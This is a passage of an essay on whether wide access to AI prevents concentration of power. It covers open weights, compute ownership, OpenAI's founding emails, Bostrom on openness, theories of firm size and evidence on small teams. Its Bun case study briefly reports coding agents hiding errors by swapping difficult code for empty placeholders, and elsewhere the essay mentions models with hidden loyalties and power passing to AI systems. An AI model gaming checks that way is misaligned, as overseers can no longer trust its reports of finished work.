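Wide access to AI doesn't clearly prevent this kind of loss. Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for much of it, because a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A thousand small firms with the same AI would face that pressure at least as much as one monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues also think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, so that no small group of people ends up holding it. Access to AI also differs from owning an asset that pays an income. A cashier who loses their job can't live on a free chatbot, but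 could live on a share of AI profits or a government payment funded by them.

### What governments and companies could each do

Governments can imprison people, seize their property and send them to war. Companies legally can't, so a government with sole control of advanced AI would be more dangerous in the short run than a company with the same technology. But a democratic government also operates under more formal restraints than an AI company does, including courts, a legislature that controls its budget, and elections that let voters remove its leaders.

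Companies answer mainly to competitors, customers, employees and the law. The law matters most if a company becomes very powerful. Alexander hopes that governments would restrain an AI monopoly, but a government can do this only while it is stronger than the company and independent of it. A company could weaken the government's strength or independence by supplying the systems it runs on or by spending heavily to influence laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company with a temporary lead could file patents on an enormous scale or help write international rules that keep rivals out.

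AI weakens some of these restraints for both. Drago and Laine cite Silicon Valley perks, such as free meals and laundry, to show how much bargaining power skilled employees have had. An AI company that needed few engineers would have less to fear if they resigned over its plans. Soldiers and civil servants would lose influence over a government in the same way.

The most worrying case combines a company's technology with a government's force. For example, Zuckerberg would give US officials early checkpoints, which would also give them a period of exclusive access. During that period, outsiders would have to trust the officials to use the models only for repairs.

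A company that controls AI can exercise power without a coup by cutting off a customer, charging one customer more than another, refusing certain topics or keeping its best model for favoured partners. Refusals can hurt customers even when the company means well, as Hugging Face found in July.

Shaping the answers would be harder to notice. Suppose 50 million voters consult the same AI assistant and its owner biases the answers enough to change one vote in a hundred. That would change half a million votes, more than the margin in many national elections. Rivals can read a biased newspaper and criticise it, but each user of an assistant sees only their own conversations. Researchers can detect some bias by asking the same questions from many accounts, but they could miss bias that an assistant tailors to users it knows well.

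A company has more of this power when the alternatives to its model are worse. A customer it refuses to serve loses little if a rival has a nearly equal model, but much more if the best rival is two years behind.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about control

OpenAI's founders worried about one person controlling advanced AI, first at Google and later within their own group. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought this "distributed" future seemed the safest. He also suggested that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it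 wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By December, Musk's draft of the launch announcement promised to spread AI as broadly as possible so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Three weeks after the launch, somebody sent him Alexander's essay against openness. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that it would make sense to become "less open" as the technology got closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

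Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared a public version of this position for *Wired* in March 2016. Under it, OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology but would give away the benefits of all its research. This promise is much weaker than Altman's in the Levy interview, because people who receive the benefits of a technology without the technology itself can't use it to resist its inventor. They also depend on the inventor to keep providing the benefits.

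Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind worried him because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman raised the same concern about Musk. Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him sole control of AGI, and that his conduct in the negotiations suggested he wanted this, although he had said he didn't. Sutskever argued that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become the dictator if he chose. Sutskever also asked why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk called off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit.

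The emails are a good reason not to rely on anyone's intentions. Everyone involved had said that no single person should control AI, but within two years they no longer trusted one another to mean it. The emails are imperfect evidence, since they came out through a lawsuit between the participants and through OpenAI's own blog, and people bargaining over money and job titles have reasons to accuse each other of ambition.

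### Weights without computers

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself remedy concentration, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them on suitable chips. Suppose that one copy of a model needs eight high-end chips. A university with 800 chips can run 100 copies at once, and a company with a million chips can run 125,000. The company can therefore get 1,250 times as much work done with the same model. OpenAI learned early how much hardware matters. In September 2016, it was discussing terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

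A few companies own most AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The estimates rest partly on analysts' guesses and leave out some chips, including those smuggled into China.

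The companies best known for their AI models own little of the computing power behind them. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still rented most of the computing power they used in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers, although Google's own lab, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic.

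An AI lab that tried to seize power would be using other companies' machines, and those companies could cut off its access. But they could also cut off a lab that had done nothing wrong, and a government could pressure five companies much more easily than millions of users.

No single company is close to controlling a majority of the world's compute. If DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's chips, it has about 12%. It would need to get more than seven times as much intelligence from each chip as everyone else to have more in total than all of them combined. A self-improving system might achieve that, but a company wouldn't gain such a lead through ordinary competition.

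Open weights therefore remove only one way of controlling people. A business can move an open-weight model from one cloud company to another, so the developer can't cut the business off or raise the price. To run the model at any large scale, though, the business still needs somebody's data centre. Zuckerberg's plan for a free or cheap service deals with the shortage of chips, but its users would depend on Meta for those chips.

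### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom covered much of this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where "openness" mostly means publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. An open-weight release can share less than that, because a company can publish a finished model without explaining how to build the next one. His conclusions about the race between labs therefore apply best to open research, while those about who gets to use AI also apply well to open weights.

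He thinks openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. If everybody has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. He thinks this could be important, depending on whose preferences would otherwise prevail.

The same closeness between rivals makes it harder to be careful. If a lab needs six more months to make a finished system safe and a rival is one month behind, the lab loses its lead by doing the work. It could also lose its lead if safety measures make its system run a hundred times slower. With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate precautions, and agreement becomes harder as their number grows. Bostrom's concern is the opposite of the one in the coup scenario. A lab with a comfortable lead has time to pause, but it can also use that lead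 to dominate.

Openness also affects who gains influence. If algorithms are free, power depends on owning computers, which money can buy. Bostrom points out that this would favour existing governments and wealthy people over a lab that happened to make a breakthrough. Anyone who trusts the present distribution of power more than a lucky company might welcome that, but it would work against the aims of people who support openness because they want to weaken the powerful.

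The effect reverses if ideas are the scarce resource. A closed lab has to make every discovery itself, so a large lab's advantage is more than proportional to its size. In an open field, a small team might need to add only the last idea. Suppose one lab has 1,000 researchers and 100 teams have ten each. If the chance of winning grows with the square of a group's size, the large lab wins 99% of the time. If it grows in proportion to size, the large lab wins half the time and one of the small teams wins the other half. Openness would give small teams a real chance, but it would also make it more likely that some unknown group of ten gains decisive power. A small team could rent the computers it needed to build the final system.

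Bostrom doubts that competition among many AI systems would keep people safe. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. He accepts that AI systems could compete for people's business as companies do, but only if a strong state enforces the rules. Without one, he thinks people would be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek the protection of stronger powers. On this view, a balance of power among AI systems needs a government to enforce the rules, and that government must be kept in check too.

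He ends up favouring partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, whether or not the project publishes its code.

### Activists and their own models

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation gives the best reply to the point about compute. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, he imagines an activist working alone with one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, the government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, none of them sees her requests. Paid services also usually require a bank card, which excludes billions of people.

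She doesn't need to match the state's computing power. One assistant that can write, translate and program may let a few people do the work of an office. Gladstein says his foundation has equipped dozens of prominent activists with AI assistants in the past year. Activists have used such tools to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples come from someone who runs the training, and he doesn't compare the results with what similar activists achieved with closed models. But the privacy argument doesn't depend on these examples, because a company can't hand over conversations it never received.

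His claim that these activists can't use corporate models at all is less convincing. An exile in London may reasonably accept risks that someone in Tehran can't, and a company can offer to delete conversations. Gladstein also acknowledges that local models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents activists need. Police can seize a laptop, and a government can download the same model to search through everything it collects about its opponents. Open weights help a dissident work in private, but they may help the regime more if it has millions of messages to read and enough computers to process them.

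The supply of open models also depends on large companies. Gladstein describes how people in the industry feared for open weights when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned, and their relief when he returned. Huang had pushed Nvidia to publish its own models and to buy Hugging Face, where many people download theirs. If Nvidia stopped supporting open models, activists would keep the ones they had but might not get better ones. A public body or a group of universities could pay for open models to reduce that dependence, though whoever did so would need to find the compute.

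### Between open release and a monopoly

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks advocates of sharing offer a false choice. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he responds to Zuckerberg's essay by arguing that the opposite of open distribution with few safeguards is regulation by elected, accountable governments, not authoritarian control. He supports fair access to AI but doubts that 8.3 billion people with superintelligence would settle into a stable balance, because strategists found it hard to design one for just two nuclear powers. Even if a balance eventually emerged, the damage before then could be severe.

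Wroe is right that a law against publishing the most dangerous models needn't give anyone a monopoly. But he goes too far when he writes that nobody wants governments to have unlimited access and everyone else to have little, because Herd's hope that governments will stop others from building AGI comes close to that. Wroe's alternative also relies on governments staying accountable, which the coup and oil-state arguments give us reason to doubt, so regulation has to bind the government as well as the companies.

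Several arrangements could do part of this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that companies set rules for how their own staff use powerful models and keep records of that use. Such records would make it harder for an executive to use an unreleased system in secret. But auditors depend on what a company lets them see and publish, as METR did at Anthropic. An audit that a company can cancel or censor protects mainly against mistakes, because someone planning to abuse a model would keep the auditors away from it. Giving auditors a legal right of access would help, and so would protecting employees who report misuse.

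Legal limits on how governments use AI could preserve some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they are reluctant to carry out orders. A law could require military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, forbid any one official from changing its instructions alone, and give courts and legislators its records. Such a law would be hard to write, since commanders need weapons that work and lawyers disagree about which orders are lawful. It would also need to be in place early, because a legislature can attach conditions when an army asks for money to buy its first AI systems but has less leverage over a president who already commands loyal ones.

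Having several competing labs protects customers against refusals and high prices, and it limits what someone can achieve with a hidden loyalty. If an army buys from three unrelated suppliers and divides its work equally among them, a plotter inside one company controls at most a third of that work. Three or four labs may also find it easier than a hundred to agree on a pause, which partly answers Bostrom. But one government may have authority over all of them. If every leading lab is American and rents its computers from American companies, competition restrains the labs much better than it restrains the US government. Countries that want protection against American control would need their own labs or data centres.

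Scheduled open releases would require a lab to publish a model's weights after a fixed delay, so activists and small firms would eventually have a model that nobody could take away. The right delay is hard to choose, because a longer one gives defenders more time and the lab more power. As AI progress speeds up, a delay of the same length would also leave activists and small firms further behind. Models that could help someone make a biological weapon would need an exception.

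A promise to release the weights wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's founders were discussing how to become less open within a month of its launch. A law could require labs to deposit their weights with an independent body, which would publish them on the due date. Because that body would hold the weights of many labs, it would be a more valuable target for thieves than any single lab, and its security would have to be at least as good as the labs' own.

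## How AI could change the best size of a firm

A small firm with a model that nobody can take away still has to compete with companies that have the same model, more customers and more money. Zuckerberg expects small firms to thrive. In the Meta essay, he predicts that companies may shrink, as they did when technology firms succeeded the industrial giants, and he imagines one-person studios designing toys, furniture and clothes. Since at least the 1930s, economists have studied what determines a firm's size, and their theories only partly support his prediction.

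### Doing the work or buying it

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist if prices coordinate an economy so well. Someone with a product to make could buy each piece of work separately, as a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent a workroom and power and get yarn on credit. Coase answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, and it is hard to specify years in advance exactly what a supplier should do. An employment contract avoids much of this trouble because the employee agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits.

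He then had to explain why one big firm doesn't run the whole economy. Managing gets harder as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes, especially when the work is varied and spread over many places. Some people would also rather run a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

Suppose that finding and checking an outside supplier costs $5,000 per task. Inside the firm, the first task costs $100 to organise, the second $200, the third $300 and so on. The firm does 50 tasks itself and buys the rest, because the 50th costs $5,000 to organise and each one after that costs more.

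| Effect of AI | Cost of buying a task | Cost of organising the nth task | Tasks inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $100 × n | 50 |
| Halves both costs | $2,500 | $50 × n | 50 |
| Halves only the cost of buying | $2,500 | $100 × n | 25 |
| Halves only the cost of organising | $5,000 | $50 × n | 100 |

AI could plausibly lower either cost. Agents could make buying cheaper by comparing suppliers, drafting contracts and checking the finished work, and make organising cheaper by scheduling staff, summarising reports and detecting mistakes. Coase, using the telephone as an example, noted that most inventions change both costs, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls more. Cheaper coordination alone therefore doesn't imply smaller firms.

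Laws also affect the best size of a firm. A sales tax applies when one firm buys from another but not when a firm does the same work itself, so Coase expected such taxes to make firms larger. If a tax added $500 to each purchase, the firm in the example would do 55 tasks instead of 50. Privacy rules could have the same effect. If a hospital may let its own AI system read patients' records but may not send them to an outside company, it will do more of the work itself.

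### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of firms in which workers handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest to an expert, who knows more but has limited time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a version of this model simple enough to work through by hand.

Let each worker take a month over a project and solve its main problem alone with probability z. A worker who gets stuck asks the expert, and each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's month. The expert then has time for

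1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If workers solve 80% of problems alone and a question takes half a month, one expert can support ten of them. An expert who can solve 95% of problems brings the team's output to 9.5 projects a month. If all 11 people worked alone, they would complete 8.95, so they do better as a firm.

AI could teach the workers more, which raises z, or make questions quicker to ask and answer, which lowers h. In the table, the expert's knowledge stays at 95%.

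| Problems workers solve alone | Expert's time per question | Workers per expert | Projects as a team | Projects if everyone works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | half a month | 10 | 9.5 | 8.95 |
| 90% | half a month | 20 | 19 | 18.95 |
| 92% | half a month | 25 | 23.75 | 23.95 |
| 92% | a quarter of a month | 50 | 47.5 | 46.95 |

Better-informed workers make the team larger at first because they ask the expert fewer questions. When workers can solve 92% of problems themselves, the expert adds so little that everyone would complete more by working alone, so there is no reason to have a firm. If the time the expert spends on each question then falls from half a month to a quarter, the firm makes sense again at twice the size. The expert can then answer four questions a month instead of two, though not always with a solution.

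As knowledge becomes easier to acquire, it eventually favours working independently, while easier communication favours the firm and gives the person at its centre more to decide. A chatbot can have either effect, because a worker can ask it instead of the expert, or have it summarise the problem so that the expert can answer in a minute.

Better communication around 1900 seems to have encouraged people to work in organisations. In *The knowledge economy at the turn of the twentieth century*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) use a related model to argue that it let people give up self-employment and form teams, in which the most skilled specialised in the hardest tasks and hired others for the rest.

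### AI as an adviser, a worker or an expert

In the calculations above, AI changes what people know or how fast they talk. Ide and Talamàs instead treat AI agents as members of the firm. In their model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and every firm can rent them at the same price. The effect on firms depends on how much knowledge the agents have and whether they can carry out projects by themselves or only advise.

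They call an autonomous AI basic if it knows about as much as workers did before it arrived. When such an AI arrives, the best experts switch from helping people to supervising AI agents. The most knowledgeable workers replace them as experts, so the remaining workers get less capable advice. Firms become smaller and less productive, and their workers solve fewer problems without help.

An advanced autonomous AI matches the former experts' knowledge and can advise the least knowledgeable workers cheaply. This pushes some human experts back into routine work. Firms become larger and more productive, and their workers solve more problems on their own.

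An illustrative example from Ide and Talamàs shows how the effect changes direction as AI improves. Before AI, the most capable expert supports about 8.5 workers, who each solve roughly 76% of their problems alone. The basic agent solves only 42.5%, so it needs help more often and the same expert can supervise only 3.5 agents. The advanced agent solves 85%, so the expert can supervise 13. A forecast that firms will shrink could therefore be wrong for the next generation of AI even if it is right for this year's.

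However, the team of 13 consists of agents. One person with 13 agents and no employees is a larger firm in the model, but closely resembles the one-person studio that Zuckerberg has in mind. Anyone who predicts smaller firms should say whether they mean fewer people, fewer sales or less work done inside the firm.

If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because they can solve harder problems and don't have to compete with agents for work. Autonomous AI produces more in total but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can hand routine work to agents. A law that limited AI to advising would therefore help a novice more than a star programmer, but total output would be somewhat lower. Ide and Talamàs add that the same agent could count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people need less knowledge to become experts. It could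 then shrink firms in one country and enlarge them in the other.

The model assumes equal access to AI, as advocates of sharing want, and even then firms can become larger or smaller. It also assumes that firms have no fixed costs, meaning costs that stay the same however much they sell. This leaves out one of the main reasons large firms can undersell small ones.

### The cost of a million dollars of specialist work

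Suppose a product needs $1 million of specialist work before anyone can sell it. A small firm that sells 2,000 units has to recover $500 on each, while a large firm that sells 100,000 has to recover only $10. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 90%, those figures fall to $50 and $1, and the small firm's disadvantage shrinks from $490 to $49 per unit.

That can decide whether the small firm exists. If the product sells for $300 and each unit costs $100 to make and deliver, the small firm goes from losing $300 on every sale to earning $150. The large firm's profit per sale rises only from $190 to $199.

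Other fixed costs may not fall as much. For example, each firm might also have to spend $500,000 on advertising and $200,000 on safety certification, and AI might not reduce either cost.

| Fixed cost | Small firm, per unit | Large firm, per unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist work before AI ($1 million) | $500 | $10 | $490 |
| Specialist work with AI ($100,000) | $50 | $1 | $49 |
| Advertising ($500,000) | $250 | $5 | $245 |
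| Certification ($200,000) | $100 | $2 | $98 |

With everything included, the gap falls from $833 to $392, a drop of 53% rather than 90%. The small firm is much better off than before, but it still can't cover its costs at a price of $300. Advertising might even become more expensive. If AI lets 50 small firms make a product that only two companies made before, they all have to compete for the same customers' attention.

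The value of trust is harder to estimate. A hospital choosing software wants a supplier that will still provide support in five years, and a start-up can't prove that it will. AI may make an established name more valuable if it makes convincing websites and shoddy imitations cheaper to produce. But a small firm can sometimes gain customers' trust by selling through a known marketplace or buying insurance, though either takes part of its revenue.

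Large firms also have more records of what customers do. The firm with 100,000 customers can learn from 50 times as many as the firm with 2,000, and a model that both can download contains neither firm's records. Each additional customer probably adds less, since the hundred-thousandth rarely reveals something that the first ten thousand didn't.

Mature firms also have the advantage of experience, which AI could spread to new ones. When technology turns a firm's know-how into written knowledge, new firms can pick it up through former employees, manuals, courses, suppliers and consultants, according to IESE Business School's account of research by Beraja and Talamàs. This narrows the gap between new and mature firms. The two economists estimate that US output could be about twice what it would be without such technology. But a company can keep its written knowledge secret, and its head office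 can use it too. If AI turns a shop manager's feel for local demand into data, a chain can set prices and stock for all its shops centrally and has less reason to leave those decisions to the manager. An independent shopkeeper then loses one of the few advantages they had over the chain.

Finally, the large firm can spend its savings on more specialist work. If it still spends $1 million, it gets ten times as much as before. If customers come to expect a product of that quality, the small firm has to spend $1 million too, and the gap returns to $490. This strategy is easier than it used to be, because a company can now use compute to run more agents instead of finding and managing ten times as many specialists.

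Zuckerberg's plan to auction extra compute wouldn't prevent this. He promises everyone the lowest possible price, but a large company can buy more at that price than a small one. Buying more compute than rivals works only if customers will keep paying for improvements to the product. People may pay almost without limit for a better medicine, but few would notice the tenth round of improvements to an invoicing program. Small firms should therefore do best where a product soon becomes good enough.

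### Three claims about small teams

People who say that AI will empower small teams may mean any of these:

- Small teams can do more than they could before.
- Small teams gain on large firms.
- Corporations as a class lose power, including those that supply the AI.

The fixed-cost example gives good reason to believe that small teams can do more, since they can afford work that they couldn't before. But they won't necessarily gain on large firms. A small studio may release a better game than it could have made last year and still lose customers to a publisher whose games have improved even faster.

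Small teams could also gain on their large competitors without corporations losing power. Suppose a large publisher has $80 million of a $100 million market and small studios have the other $20 million. AI then helps the studios double their sales to $40 million at the publisher's expense, but everyone has to pay a quarter of their revenue to large AI suppliers. The studios keep $30 million, the publisher keeps $45 million and the suppliers collect $25 million. The publisher and suppliers together now have $70 million, compared with the publisher's original $80 million. If the suppliers could charge half of everyone's revenue, the large companies would have $80 million again, and the studios would keep $20 million, the same as before their sales doubled.

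How much suppliers can charge depends on how easily customers can switch. Open-weight models make switching easier because any cloud company can run them, but customers still have to pay for compute, and a few companies own most of it. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, the rent for an autonomous agent equals what the agent could produce by working alone, so the owners of compute gain a new source of income. If AI can only advise, some compute has no use and the rent falls to zero. Basic autonomous AI therefore leads to smaller firms while making the owners of compute richer.

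Zuckerberg's own historical comparison is a reason to keep these claims separate. Technology companies often have fewer employees than the old industrial giants, yet Meta's services reach billions of people. He argues that other labs mostly build AI for companies and governments, which favours large institutions, while Meta builds it for individuals. If he is right, small businesses may gain on large ones, but they would also depend on Meta, one of the largest.

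### Small firms and small gangs

The hope that AI favours small teams is hard to reconcile with the hope that it favours defenders. Zuckerberg expects both that small companies will thrive and that defenders will keep more resources than attackers. If AI lets five people do the work of 500, those five may be criminals, and tools such as ARTEX already automate parts of an intrusion. If size remains an advantage, banks and governments can protect themselves well, but they also keep that advantage over everyone smaller.

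Fixed costs limit criminals as well as businesses. Suppose a gang needs $1 million of specialist work to build its tools and expects 20 victims to pay. It has to collect $50,000 from each to break even, so it ignores small clinics that could pay only $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 90%, the gang needs $5,000 from each victim, and the clinics become worth attacking.

AI may even help small gangs more than it helps honest small firms. A gang needs no safety certificate and hardly any advertising, so it avoids much of what keeps large firms ahead in ordinary markets. Coase's theory suggests another reason. Hiring an accomplice is risky because a criminal can't sue one who cheats, and replacing the accomplice with an AI agent removes that risk. Gangs still have to launder money and avoid arrest, though, and AI may not make either much easier.

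Zuckerberg's two hopes could both come true, but in different fields. A small studio might rival a large company at designing furniture while governments keep a large advantage in tracking disease. This argument is least convincing in software, where a start-up and a gang need many of the same skills.

The best reply is that small teams can also defend the "long tail" of systems that Zuckerberg wants to secure. For example, a ten-person security firm might spend $100,000 on AI-assisted work and protect 200 clinics that use similar software, at $500 each. A clinic that did the same work alone would pay the full $100,000. Many small firms might also look for flaws in different places, and if enough do, defenders don't need one giant company to stay ahead.

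This works well for finding flaws and writing repairs, which small teams can do for others. But a small team can't make a clinic install a patch, and it can't run a large vaccine trial or arrest anyone. The security firm in the example is cheap only because it has 200 customers, so successful firms will tend to keep adding customers, even if they stay at ten people. Those ten people would have to keep attackers out of the firm's systems, and an attacker who got in could reach all 200 clinics at once.

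## What the evidence shows about small teams and large firms

Researchers have tested the claim that small teams can do more than before. They have done much less to test whether those teams are gaining on large firms or whether corporations are losing power. In an experiment, researchers can give some people AI and compare their work with other people's within a day. To find out who is winning a market, they have to follow sales and profits for years, and the AI agents that might change the result are still new. So there is good evidence about what people can produce with AI, but not much about whether that work is profitable.

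### One person with AI against a team of two

Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, each spent a day developing ideas for new products, packaging or advertising. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. All participants worked on real problems from their own business units, and expert judges scored the proposals without knowing how each was produced.

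| | Proposals | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

On average, a person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. AI helped pairs much less, and the rise in their average could easily be due to chance. For people working alone, AI seems to have supplied a good part of what a colleague would have. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Perhaps the most useful result for a small firm without a research department is that employees who rarely developed products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone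 more experienced.

Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top 10%. This supports keeping teams only if a pair does better than two people working separately, and it may not. If each person has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 14.8%, compared with 15.0% for the pair. The 7.7% is uncertain, however, and somebody still has to recognise the better proposal, which AI may not help with. Participants began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people and pairs who had AI.

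The experiment supports the claim that small teams can do more, but it doesn't show that they are catching up with large ones. All the participants worked for a very large company, most had years of experience there, and they could draw on its data about real products. A competitor with two employees would have had the same GPT-4 but not that experience or data. The participants also didn't have to manufacture a product or persuade shops to stock it. Procter & Gamble can use the result too, by having its pairs work separately and produce twice as many proposals.

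The models are also more than two years old, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers say they remained independent, and they registered their main questions before collecting data.

### One engineer and 535,496 lines of code

More recent agents can do far more than suggest packaging ideas. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript software. In May 2026 he supervised AI agents that translated all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

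Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he organised the work:

1. He spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust.
2. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file, at least two others looked only for faults, and another made the corrections. At the busiest times, about 64 agents were working at once.
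4. The agents then worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
5. They fixed the remaining faults until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests.

At first, agents interfered with one another's files, and some made errors disappear by replacing difficult code with empty placeholders. Sumner generally changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones.

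Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, so this is not a case of a lone programmer doing the work of a company. He also used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released, so an independent programmer would have had trouble doing the same that month. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the work would have cost about $165,000. That is much less than three engineers would cost for a year at $200,000 each, but more than many two-person firms could spend on a project that brings in no new customers.

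Sumner says he would never have done the rewrite without AI, because Bun couldn't pause bug fixes and new features for a year. So the agents made a project worth doing that otherwise wasn't, rather than replacing three engineers. This is good evidence that a small team can do more with AI.

The task also suited AI unusually well. The old code showed exactly what the new code should do, and the tests ran more than a million checks on the result. A founder with only an idea for a product has no such code or tests. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the new version, which is what an engineer wants from a translation. A new company needs people to notice its product, but Sumner didn't have to find users because Bun already had 22 million downloads a month.

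The first version of Bun may be the better example of a small team's success, since Sumner wrote it alone in a year, before AI could write much of the code. However, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner rushed into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve and produced mediocre engineering. Kelley may not be neutral about his language losing a well-known project, but if he is right, the agents may have been partly repairing the results of one person working too fast.

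Relying on a single model is another risk for a small team. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when Fable was unavailable because of US export controls. A company halfway through a similar project would have had to stop or finish it with another model.

### Business advice in Kenya

Most small businesses are very different from Bun. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Most of them made between about $15 and $340 a month. The researchers randomly gave half the entrepreneurs an adviser on WhatsApp based on GPT-4, and the other half a standard business guide. Over the next two months, they asked both groups about their revenue and profits.

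On average, the adviser made no measurable difference. The data are compatible with a small loss or a modest gain, but they rule out improvements as large as other experiments have found for writing and customer support. Entrepreneurs whose businesses performed below the median before the trial lost nearly 10% because of the adviser, while those above the median may have gained about 15%. The loss is more certain, since the gain could still be zero.

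Suppose that two small shops have equal access to AI, and that one earns $100 a month and the other $200. If the first then loses 10% and the second gains 15%, they earn $90 and $230, and the gap widens from twice as much to more than two and a half times as much.

In 2024 the researchers attributed the split in results to the weaker entrepreneurs asking for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that the split came from which advice people chose to follow, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. For example, a milk seller who is given five ways to expand still has to work out which one would ruin her business.

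This fits poorly with Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI which can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most. The weaker entrepreneurs weren't necessarily the least knowledgeable, since some may have had worse locations or less money. The model also assumes that people can use good advice once they have it. Less experienced employees at Procter & Gamble did benefit, perhaps because they only had to hand in a proposal, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to act on the advice and live with the results.

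The trial gives some support to the claim that stronger small businesses can do more, but it is evidence against that claim for weaker ones. It didn't include large companies, so it can't show whether either group gained on them. Newer models might give better advice, and an agent that keeps the accounts or orders the stock leaves the business owner fewer chances to make mistakes. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year, so older and more established owners might respond differently.

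### Solo founders and the firms that failed

Some start-ups with a handful of employees have tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and people who expect AI to favour small teams often point to them. These companies show that a small team can succeed, but lists of them are poor evidence of how likely success is, because they leave out the companies that failed (survivorship bias). Sumner writes that ambitious projects like his usually end up in "the graveyard of dead side projects".

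Suppose 1,000 people each start a company alone, and another 5,000 start 1,000 companies in teams of five. Ten of the solo companies and 50 of the team companies reach $10 million in annual revenue, and the rest earn nothing.

| | Solo founders | Teams of five |
|---|---|---|
| People who tried | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Companies that succeeded | 10 | 50 |
| Total revenue | $100 million | $500 million |
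| Revenue per person at the successful companies | $10 million | $2 million |
| Revenue per person who tried | $100,000 | $100,000 |

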